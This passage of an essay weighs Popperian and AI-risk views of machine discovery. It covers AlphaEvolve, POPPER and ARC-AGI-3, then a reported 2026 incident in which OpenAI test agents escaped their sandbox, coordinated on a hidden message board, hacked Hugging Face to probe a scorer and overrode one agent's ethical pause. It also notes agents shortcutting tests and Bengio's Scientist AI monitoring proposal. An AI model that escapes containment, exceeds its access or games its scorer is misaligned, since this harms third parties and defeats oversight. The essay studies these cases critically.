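Unlike mutations, the guesses are not blind. FunSearch used small models, needed millions of suggestions and gained nothing from larger models. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of suggestions, and it does better as its model improves. Deutsch had objected that evolutionary programs would need judges as intelligent as the minds they were looking for. In AlphaEvolve, a simple function judges the suggestions, and any intelligence goes into making them.

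Supplying that simple function takes people a lot of work. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides it, and according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led it to valid solutions. For example, if a function rounds off distances when checking whether discs overlap, a program can raise its score by letting them overlap slightly. Somebody then has to notice the fault and work out what the function should have measured, which is also conjecture and criticism.

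AlphaEvolve also found a way to speed up the training of the models that generate its suggestions. This is a real but limited case of AI improving AI. Google's engineers chose the target and decided how to measure success.

### One run of POPPER

In POPPER, a system that researchers at Stanford and Harvard named after the philosopher Karl Popper, users supply the guess and language models design the tests. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2 (IL-2), a protein that immune cells use as a signal.

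One model proposes a test after reading only the names and descriptions of the columns in a collection of biological data. If it could look at the data first, it might pick a test that it knew would succeed. Another model writes and runs the code for the test. The result is a *p*-value, the probability of data at least this striking if there were no real effect. POPPER converts each *p*-value into a factor and multiplies the factors together:

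$$e=\kappa\,p^{\kappa-1},\qquad 0<\kappa<1$$

The published figures fit *κ* = 1/2, which makes the factor 1/(2√*p*).

| Round | What the test looks for | *p*-value | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical contact between the ZAP70 protein and proteins in the IL-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Activity of ZAP70 and IL-2 pathway genes rising and falling together across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
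| 3 | Inherited variants that affect both ZAP70 and the pathway | none | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 4 | Rare ZAP70 mutations in people with related immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The third test failed to run. Huang and colleagues give no factor for it, but their final total is correct only if the failure counts as 0.5.

POPPER declares the hypothesis validated once the total reaches 10, if the users accept a 10 per cent chance of error. If ZAP70 had no effect on IL-2, each factor would average at most 1, whatever the earlier tests had found, so the total would also average at most 1. Because the total is never negative, it could then be 10 or more at most a tenth of the time. This limit on errors holds even though POPPER stops as soon as the total is high enough, which would make many older methods of combining tests unreliable.

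In trials, POPPER validated 8 to 10 per cent of false hypotheses and about 60 per cent of true ones. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians did about as well on some of the same tasks, but POPPER was nearly ten times as fast.

Popper would have objected to the use of his name. POPPER tries to refute the claim that ZAP70 has *no* effect on IL-2, whereas Popper would have tried to refute the hypothesis that it has one, by deriving a consequence that might turn out to be false. When the first test found no sign of the contact it was meant to detect, this only halved the running total. At the end POPPER labels the hypothesis "validated", a status Popper thought no theory could have.

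The guarantee also depends on an assumption that the second test probably breaks. It assumes that if ZAP70 has no effect on IL-2, there will be nothing for any of the tests to find. But the immune cells called T cells use ZAP70 and also make IL-2. Tissues with many T cells will therefore show more activity in both genes, whether or not one regulates the other. Popper would not have called this a severe test, because biologists who had never heard of the hypothesis would expect the same result. (ZAP70 does in fact help to switch on IL-2, so the conclusion was right.)

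Huang and colleagues knew of this danger and had a language model screen out irrelevant tests. Without this screening, the error rate on the biological hypotheses rose to 30 per cent or more. But they created their false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data, which removes every correlation, including those due to a shared cause. The low error rates therefore do not show how often POPPER would wrongly conclude that one gene affects another when the two are merely active in the same cells. The doctor who trusted the pneumonia records made the same kind of mistake about asthma.

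The three systems divide the work as follows:

| System | Problem | Guess | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | People | Model writes one function | People |
| AlphaEvolve | People | Model edits whole programs | People |
| POPPER | People | People or another model | Model, using data that people collected |

Engineers could connect a system that guesses to one that designs tests, but people would still choose the problem, and Deutsch considers that choice the most important part.

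### Quantum gravity and the story behind it

On 24 September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch what would persuade him that a language model had become an AGI. Altman asked whether it would be enough if a future GPT-8 worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could "tell you its story of how it did it", including why it had chosen that problem, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it*. Such a theory would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics, and physicists have no accepted one. Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

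Deutsch's reason appears in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your*. He thinks human thought consists mainly of choosing motivations, rather than mechanically turning them into actions as a model turns a prompt into output. People know that others are general intelligences from those others' stories, which include what they thought was worth working on.

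This answer is an advance on 2012, when Deutsch offered no way to tell whether a machine had created an explanation. It is also a concession to the companies that train language models, because Deutsch did not deny that GPT-8 could create a theory, even though Altman had specified that it would still look like a language model producing output.

Windows Central objects that a machine might solve quantum gravity and still be poor at other subjects. Deutsch would presumably answer that the ability to create explanations is all or nothing, so one new theory of that depth would be enough to show that the machine has it. Someone who doubts his claim about universality has no reason to accept that answer and could regard GPT-8 as a brilliant specialist.

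The story would be hard to check, because a language model can write a convincing account of how it reached an answer even when that account does not match the calculation inside it. People's accounts are unreliable too, and Einstein was inconsistent about how much a famous experiment on the speed of light had influenced him. The theory would also be hard to check, because no particle accelerator comes near the energies at which theories of quantum gravity are expected to differ most. Physicists would have to judge it largely by argument, at least at first.

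### Relativity from old books

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (The Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he complains that current systems can prove conjectures and play Go, but cannot invent good conjectures and could not have invented Go.

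Zahavy (2026), who also works at Google DeepMind, gives reasons in *LLMs can't jump* to expect language models to fail. Zahavy argues that Einstein had very little data to learn from. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's weight is proportional to its resistance to being pushed. The only known conflict with Newton's theory was the oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on the hypothetical planet Vulcan. A learner that worked only by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. Einstein instead began in 1907 with the thought that acceleration feels like gravity.

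Zahavy accepts that a language model could notice the conflict between Newton's mechanics and the theory of electromagnetism, and that it could plausibly derive the rest of the discovery if someone gave it Einstein's physical principles. But he thinks it could not invent those principles, because doing so takes a simulation of the physical world, which text alone does not provide. Einstein's thought experiments can be described in a few sentences, though, so it is not clear why a system trained on text could not produce one.

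Hassabis's 1911 cut-off would also put the step that Zahavy considers decisive in the training data. Einstein published his idea about acceleration in 1907, and by 1911 he had used it to argue that gravity bends light. A system trained on everything up to 1911 could read about the idea and would mainly have to find the right mathematics, which Zahavy thinks a machine could do.

Mentat's *The Einstein test* describes a later version, from May 2026, in which the system learns only from physics before 1905 and has to arrive at special relativity. A machine could pass this test by copying. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had already published the central equations in 1904, but he treated the altered time in them as a device for calculation, whereas Einstein said it was the time moving clocks would show. To catch a machine that only repeated Lorentz, a judge would have to ask what the formulas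 meant. Mentat adds that a hobbyist who tried an experiment of this kind got flashes of the right idea, followed by confusion. There is far less text from before 1905 than a modern model trains on, so a machine might fail only because it had too little to learn from.

Researchers can avoid that problem by asking a modern model about discoveries made after its training. On OpenAI's forum, Gabriel Manso of MIT described such a test, using 260 recent papers in seven fields. GPT-5.5 did better in quantum physics than in general relativity. But each question included the premises the model needed, so the test measures reasoning from given assumptions, which Zahavy already grants, rather than the invention of new ones.

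Zahavy's history of general relativity also shows how an automatic test can reject a good idea. By early 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had found equations very close to the final ones, but they dropped them because the equations did not seem to give Newton's law where gravity is weak. The fault was in their assumption about weak, unchanging gravity, and it took them about two years to find it. A scoring function for AlphaEvolve with that assumption built in would have given the right theory a low score every time.

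Zahavy suggests that a machine could search for such faults by leaving out different requirements and seeing what satisfies the rest. Einstein was working with seven, so there are only 128 combinations to try, which seems feasible. Leaving out the match with Newton would have allowed the good equations. But the mistake was in the calculation that compared the equations with Newton's law, rather than in the requirements themselves, so the machine would still have had to check that calculation.

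### Sutton on generating and evaluating

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that machines can already make discoveries, but not by generating text or images alone. He argued this in a speech, "AI Creativity and Discovery", that he put online at the end of May 2026. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real* sets out his argument:

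1. Discovery requires producing varied ideas, evaluating them and keeping the good ones.
2. A generative model trained only on examples produces varied outputs.
3. It has no way of its own to tell which of the new ones are good.
4. So when it does produce something new and valuable, the value goes unrecognised and "it flickers away and is lost".

Sutton illustrates this with an old joke about a referee who says a paper is both new and good, but that the new parts are bad and the good parts are old. He exempts systems that evaluate what they produce, and names the theorem prover AlphaProof, Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, and AlphaGo, which became famous for a move that surprised expert players. AlphaGo can judge a move by whether it improves the chance of winning, and Claude Code can judge code by whether it passes its tests. AlphaEvolve also meets his conditions.

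The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) accepts Sutton's point about evaluation but argues that his exemptions undermine his verdict on language models. He exempts Claude Code, for example, which is a language model with tools for running and testing what it writes. His claim therefore covers only models that do not evaluate their output while they run. By 2026 the leading language models wrote long chains of reasoning, checked some of their own steps and used programs to test their answers, so his claim clearly applied to few of them.

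He also lists AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a system capable of discovery. But AlphaFold learned mainly from examples of proteins whose shapes biologists had already measured. Either its correct predictions for other proteins count as discoveries, in which case training on examples can lead to discoveries after all, or AlphaFold should not be on the list.

The investor Marc Andreessen (2026) replied that nobody had good definitions of "novel" or "discovery" before AI, so people will create many new things with it and never quite know what to call them. He is right about the hard cases, but a previously unknown way to multiply tables of numbers, which anyone can check, is a discovery in any ordinary sense of the word.

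Sutton and Popper agree that learning needs trial and the elimination of error, but they differ over how errors are eliminated. All of Sutton's examples have a clear standard of success, such as a win or a passed test, and The Decoder notes that nobody knows how far his approach extends beyond such cases. Einstein had no such standard in 1907, when he had to decide that a theory which predicted almost everything correctly was unsatisfactory. Surprising moves in Go therefore count as discoveries by Sutton's standard but not as explanations by Deutsch's.

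### Learning the rules of a strange game

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, removes some of the help that people gave AlphaEvolve. Its small games come without instructions, so a player has to experiment to learn the controls, the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, while the best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent.

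By July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30 per cent. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. On the same day the model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other companies' models. The gap suggests that the remaining difficulty lay more in keeping track of what the model had seen and tried than in thinking of what the rules might be.

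These scores count against the view that language models can only reproduce what they have read. To play an unfamiliar game well, a model has to form some idea of the rules, act on it and change it when the game responds unexpectedly. But designers made each game's rules for people to discover quickly, and the game responds to every action immediately. A scientist may wait years for a result and cannot be sure that the problem has a solution.

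A high score also needs checking, because there may be an easier way to get it. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, asks AI agents to work out the rules of hidden simulated worlds. In early runs, agents could see old logs, and some tried to read about previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments. A human scientist would read earlier work too, but a score obtained this way is weak evidence that the agent can work out the rules itself.

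### Proofs and what they explain

Mathematics has the strictest tests. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from earlier ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that the manuscripts include a result about the Riemann zeta function, central to the study of prime numbers, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. By 7 October, mathematicians outside the company had had one day to read the manuscripts.

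Even when a proof passes Lean's checks, a person has to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the claim in the manuscript, and judge whether it was worth proving. The total of 722 also excludes any problems the model tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI, a research group, did count failures when it tested AI on 68 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. AI solved 2 of them within the group's fixed budget. AlphaEvolve's success rate was much higher, at about 20 per cent, but its problems had a score that could rise gradually, while an unfinished proof usually gives no such signal.

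Not all proofs explain their results. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more than a thousand cases. Many mathematicians were disappointed because the proof showed that the theorem was true without giving them much idea why. Lean would accept a valid proof whether or not it explained its result. So a large number of verified proofs is strong evidence that machines can find valid arguments, including ones no person had found, but weaker evidence that they can make a subject easier to understand.

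### Physics and open-ended research

Machines have also contributed conjectures in theoretical physics. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, a February 2026 paper, concerns gluons, the particles that bind quarks together. Its human authors had worked out several cases of a quantity that physicists usually assumed was zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro used these cases to guess a simple formula for any number of gluons, and another OpenAI model proved it. A follow-up paper, also written with AI's help, extended the work to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

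The formula was a new guess, and it survived criticism. An inductivist can point out that the model found it by generalising from cases, and a Popperian can answer that the cases did not determine the formula. But it does not meet the standard that Altman and Deutsch agreed on. The physicists chose the problem, and the formula describes how gluons behave under existing equations. The follow-up work on gravitons also starts from existing equations, so it does not address what happens where those equations fail, which a theory of quantum gravity would have to explain.

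Research without a formula to check is harder still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers reviewed the results and rejected both. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the reviewers may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the agents succeeded at the parts of the work that could be checked by running code, and failed at the parts that required judging whether the findings answered the question.

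## Safety proposals and incidents as tests of both views, 2025 and 2026

Much of the Popperian case against fears of AI implies that an AI is either an obedient tool, dangerous only through the people who use it, or a person, whom others can reason with. Laws against misuse would deal with the tool, and an open society with the person. An agent that can do all the engineering in a research project but cannot judge the findings is hard to place in either category.

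### Obedient tools and disobedient people

In "Beyond Reward and Punishment", Deutsch notes that elementary books on computing introduce the computer as TOM, the Totally Obedient Moron. He thinks the name fits every program so far, because none has any idea what it is doing or why. An AGI in his sense would be a DATA, a Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application, which chooses its own aims. He doubts that anyone could test for this kind of disobedience, because a pupil who took lessons in disobedience and passed the exam would be doing what the school wanted.

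But a program can do things its makers did not want without choosing any aims. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. It spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of machines. The program was obedient in the sense that it carried out every instruction he had written, but all programs are obedient in that sense, so calling a program obedient does not show that it is safe.

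Morris's program could not adapt, and programmers stopped it within days. Deutsch would expect any system confined to one purpose to fail in a similar way, because he thinks such confinement makes a mind bad at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. The dilemma therefore fails in an important way only if a system can get around unforeseen obstacles, against its makers' wishes, without being able to create explanations.

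### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models escaped the isolated systems they were supposed to work in and reached the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person had directed them to do this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident.

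OpenAI intended the agents, each a separate run of a model, to work alone. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had set up a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in about five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents on the board had tasks that the test's designers had mistakenly made impossible.

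In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents seemed to be looking for answers, and quoted OpenAI's statement that the models had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". A month later, METR judged that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the required answers without solving the tasks. But they had also read the paper that describes the test, and concluded that the scorer would reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. They attacked another company to get around this check, but OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include it, and their scores did not improve.

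This account of the agents' aims is provisional. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI tools to analyse about 1,300 very long records, though they describe these tools as often unreliable. They inferred the motives largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may not match the calculations that produced the behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title as the report that some agents joined for other reasons, such as finding solutions to their own tasks, and that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

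### Negligence, subgoals or bad explanations

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, treats the models as tools. In a podcast interview with Mounk, he blamed the incident on "incompetence and negligence". OpenAI had turned off its usual safety controls, which he considers reasonable in a test, but ran the test in a badly designed environment. He thinks it is misleading to picture a thousand agents conspiring, because OpenAI had run one program many times. He says a product can do damage without intending anything, like a toy that a child might choke on.

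A Popperian could adopt Kaplan's account, although Kaplan does not argue from Popper. Some of OpenAI's findings support the account. OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with the instructions and software it uses for customers, and found that the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. The company had not been monitoring the agents' written reasoning in the July test. It improved its monitoring system after studying the incident, and says the version it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

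Kaplan is probably right about who was responsible, but his account changes what it means to call an AI a tool, because nobody was using the models to attack Hugging Face. If an impossible task and a missing monitor can lead a tool to attack a company, people have to guard against its makers' mistakes as well as its users' intentions. Bostrom warned about mistakes of this kind. Unlike a toy, an AI can also look for ways around the restrictions people put on it.

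The risk side can point to the agents' subgoals. Access, information and passwords are useful for almost any task, and OpenAI found that some agents began collecting them for the group without considering whether this would help with their own tasks. Both OpenAI and one of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, call the incident "a major warning shot".

However, the agents took goals from one another, whereas Bostrom's ideal agent protects its final goal from change. One agent wrote that it should not harm a real company's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued. The company says the causes also included training that had rewarded some complex forms of cheating. An agent without any fixed goal can therefore be dangerous because it has learned bad habits and is easily led.

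A Popperian would be most interested in the agents' theory about the scorer, because it described something they could not observe and they tested it. Some ended their own runs, risking failure, so that the others could learn how the scorer responded. This looks like conjecture and criticism, but the agents never discovered that their central assumption was false. Deutsch could say that creativity forced into a single channel had failed at an unexpected problem, as he predicted. But the agents had already solved enough unexpected problems to get through two companies' defences.

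Some agents refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." These refusals might suggest that people could reason with such systems, but a model trained on human writing would also be likely to produce human objections. The agent that resumed after a one-word order shows that such an objection may be easy to override.

If the agents were creating explanations, a Popperian who keeps to the dilemma must accept that, on Deutsch's all-or-nothing view, they were people and OpenAI wronged them by making them work on impossible tasks. If they were not, the Popperian must accept that systems that are not people can defeat their makers' precautions without anyone telling them to. It seems better to say that the agents were not people, because they showed little sign of choosing problems for their own sake. The incident does not establish that such systems could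 cause a catastrophe. OpenAI began shutting down the tests after a security alert on 19 July, and says its customers' data was unaffected.

### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, wants to build a system called Scientist AI as an alternative to both an obedient assistant and a person. He describes it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), written with colleagues including Michael Cohen, who also devised the argument about the camera and the photograph. They argue that an AI must have three properties to escape human control: intelligence, the means to act in the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it would have no goals, and its only action would be to give probabilities.

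The design has two main parts. A world model generates theories about what caused the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. The paper avoids equations, but its description amounts to

$$P(y\mid x,D)=\sum_T P(y\mid x,T)\,P(T\mid D),\qquad P(T\mid D)\propto 2^{-\ell(T)}\,P(D\mid T)$$

Here *D* is the data, *x* is a question, *y* is a possible answer, and *T* is a theory that takes *ℓ*(*T*) bits to state. In the second formula, a theory gets more weight if it is shorter or makes the data more probable.

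Scientist AI could be used to check the actions of other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software update. Suppose two theories about the update fit the data equally well. The first gives it a 0.1 per cent chance of causing serious harm, and the second gives it a 30 per cent chance. The second theory is three bits longer, so it has one-eighth the weight of the first. The weighted average is 8/9 × 0.001 + 1/9 × 0.3, or about 3.4 per cent. If the operators accept a risk of at most 1 per cent, Scientist AI blocks the update. A system that relied only on the best theory would have allowed it.

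Scientist AI takes its weights from Solomonoff and its averaging from Bayes, so it rests on the predictive model of intelligence. But while Solomonoff's programs can be any code that prints the right symbols, Scientist AI's theories are statements about causes, in ordinary or mathematical language, and can refer to things nobody has observed. A user could ask why the update is dangerous and then question each step of the answer.

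Bengio and colleagues also borrow the idea of a test that separates rival theories. Scientist AI would suggest experiments for people to run or simulate, and the results would become part of the data. When two theories are equally probable, an experiment with a clear result provides one bit of information about which is right if they predict opposite results, and none if they predict the same result. Popper would also have chosen an experiment on which the theories disagree, but he would not have assigned them probabilities.

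### Keeping goals out

Language models learn to continue text that people wrote in pursuit of goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) worry that a model may therefore learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Training it to please users gives it a further incentive to influence them. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the research organisation that Bengio founded, traces flattery and unintended goals to this kind of training.

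The 2026 design would first rewrite its training data. If someone wrote "AI will never surpass humans", the new data would record only that this person wrote it, and the system would treat the truth of the sentence as a separate unknown. One component, the Explainer, proposes such unknowns, and another, the Predictor, assigns them probabilities. A user could then ask what is true instead of what a person would say.

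The effects of the system's answers would also play no part in its training. Suppose forecasting a candidate's defeat makes her supporters stay at home. Training that rewarded forecasts for coming true would favour a system that caused this effect. The Predictor would instead learn from a fixed collection of data, and nobody would choose between versions of it based on what happened after people read its forecasts. It could still predict that publishing the forecast would change the election, but its training would not reward it for the change.

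Bengio and colleagues support this argument with a theorem. Group all possible Predictors by how well they perform in training, and let *R* be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. Let *C* be the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Then

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor})\le C\times R$$

If *R* is one in a trillion and training multiplies the share by at most a thousand, the probability is at most one in a billion, but nobody has measured either number. The argument for a tiny *R* is that a serious plot would require many coordinated errors. If a plot needs twenty dangerous actions to pass as safe, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of passing, the chance that all twenty pass is 10⁻²⁰. However, if one false assumption would let all of them pass, the chance could be one in ten. The researchers acknowledge that dangerous Predictors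 could be much more common if the relevant errors hardly affect performance in training.

### Whether understanding needs a choice of problems

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope" can exist without any preference about what happens. Deutsch's view implies this is impossible, because he counts a thinker's aims among the ideas it creates. He says an AGI must choose which ideas to consider, using "methods, criteria, and objectives that are also the program's own". If he is right, Scientist AI will either fail to create deep explanations or begin to choose its own problems and so no longer be the goalless system Bengio wants.

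Bengio's side can answer that someone else may choose the problem. Scientists sometimes make discoveries while working on problems their employers gave them. The 2026 design puts any agency needed for creative thought into separate software that people can inspect.

But a large problem contains smaller ones, and a scientist has to decide which to pursue. Scientist AI could pursue whichever would reduce its uncertainty most. That rule works well when the right theory is already among those it is considering. But in 1907 the known theories left little uncertainty about gravity, so if Einstein had followed the rule, he would probably have worked on something else.

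Bengio and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. They compare the search for theories to a visually impaired person's search for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The searcher can use patterns in the terrain to guess where other mountains might be, but cannot know that none is missing. They would start the system with every theory scientists have already proposed, and they accept that it might still miss a better one. This is close to Popper's view that scientific knowledge is always provisional. Scientist AI could be useful even if Deutsch is right, because tasks such as checking a software update rarely require a new fundamental theory.

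### Doubts among people who fear AI

Some people who share Bengio's fears doubt his solution. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that a system barred from exploring will fall behind its rivals, and that nobody can learn causes from observations without acting or making causal assumptions. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because the data can include experiments by people or other programs. The first is harder to answer, because waiting for people to run experiments takes time.

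Companies also want systems that act. Bengio and colleagues admit that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal and then doing it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his team can now build an agent on top of the honest predictor while keeping the predictor's guarantees. But the proof in the July 2026 paper covers only the Predictor and leaves the safety of such agents to other work. Wiblin reports that critics worry the approach may arrive too late to matter because the leading companies are advancing so fast.

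Christiano's argument about beings who manipulate Solomonoff's predictor also applies here. The 2025 paper replies that a hidden agenda would make a theory longer and so reduce its weight. This assumes that the agenda is added to an honest theory, but in Christiano's argument the beings' program can be shorter than the honest one. The paper's better reply is that a system with limited computing power could devote little of it to theories that need a lot of calculation, and simulating a universe would need an enormous amount.

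Bengio and colleagues would require the Explainer's reasons to improve the predictions, which makes a false but plausible story harder to sustain, but they concede that the network might still contain knowledge that never appears in those reasons. They also have not yet written a complete procedure for separating facts from claims in the training data. *AI Safety* recommends using independent checks and other controls alongside Scientist AI, so that people do not have to rely on its predictions alone.

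### Where the recommendations meet

Deutsch's objections to controlling AGIs do not apply to current AI systems. He says that a present-day AI is not a disabled AGI, so narrowing what it can do does it no harm. He could therefore accept all the restrictions that OpenAI introduced after July. He also opposes evolving an AGI from a population of ape-like programs in a virtual world. He thinks this would cause vast suffering and, if it succeeded, would be the most immoral experiment in history.

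If a system might be a person, the risk side would want to test it more, while Deutsch thinks testing an AGI during its creation could be counterproductive or even immoral. The table shows what each view predicts and recommends. In the Popperian column, "AGI" has Deutsch's meaning.

| Issue | Case for AI risk | Popperian critics | Same recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden capability gains | Self-improvement or cooperating copies could produce them. Prepare safeguards first. | More data and computing power will not produce an AGI, but a new idea could at any time. Keep creating knowledge, including defences. | Partly: develop defences early |
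| Fixed goals | A capable system could keep a harmful goal. Bengio would build systems without goals. | A fixed goal suits a chess program but would cripple an AGI. Let an AGI choose its goals. | Partly: Bengio and Deutsch would both avoid building an AGI around one fixed goal |
| Restrictions on systems | Agents may get around weak controls. Isolate and monitor them. | Restrictions do not harm present AIs, but an AGI might rebel against them. Restrict only systems that are not people. | **Yes** for present systems, no for AGIs |
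| Moral status | People may sympathise with machines and give them dangerous freedom. Do not build rivals that nobody can control. | Present AIs are not people, but an AGI would be. Give it full rights. | Partly: do not create an AGI carelessly |
| Slowing development | Danger grows with capability. Pause when safeguards fall behind. | A general slowdown delays knowledge that protects people. Delay only particular dangerous work. | Partly: fix a known fault before continuing |
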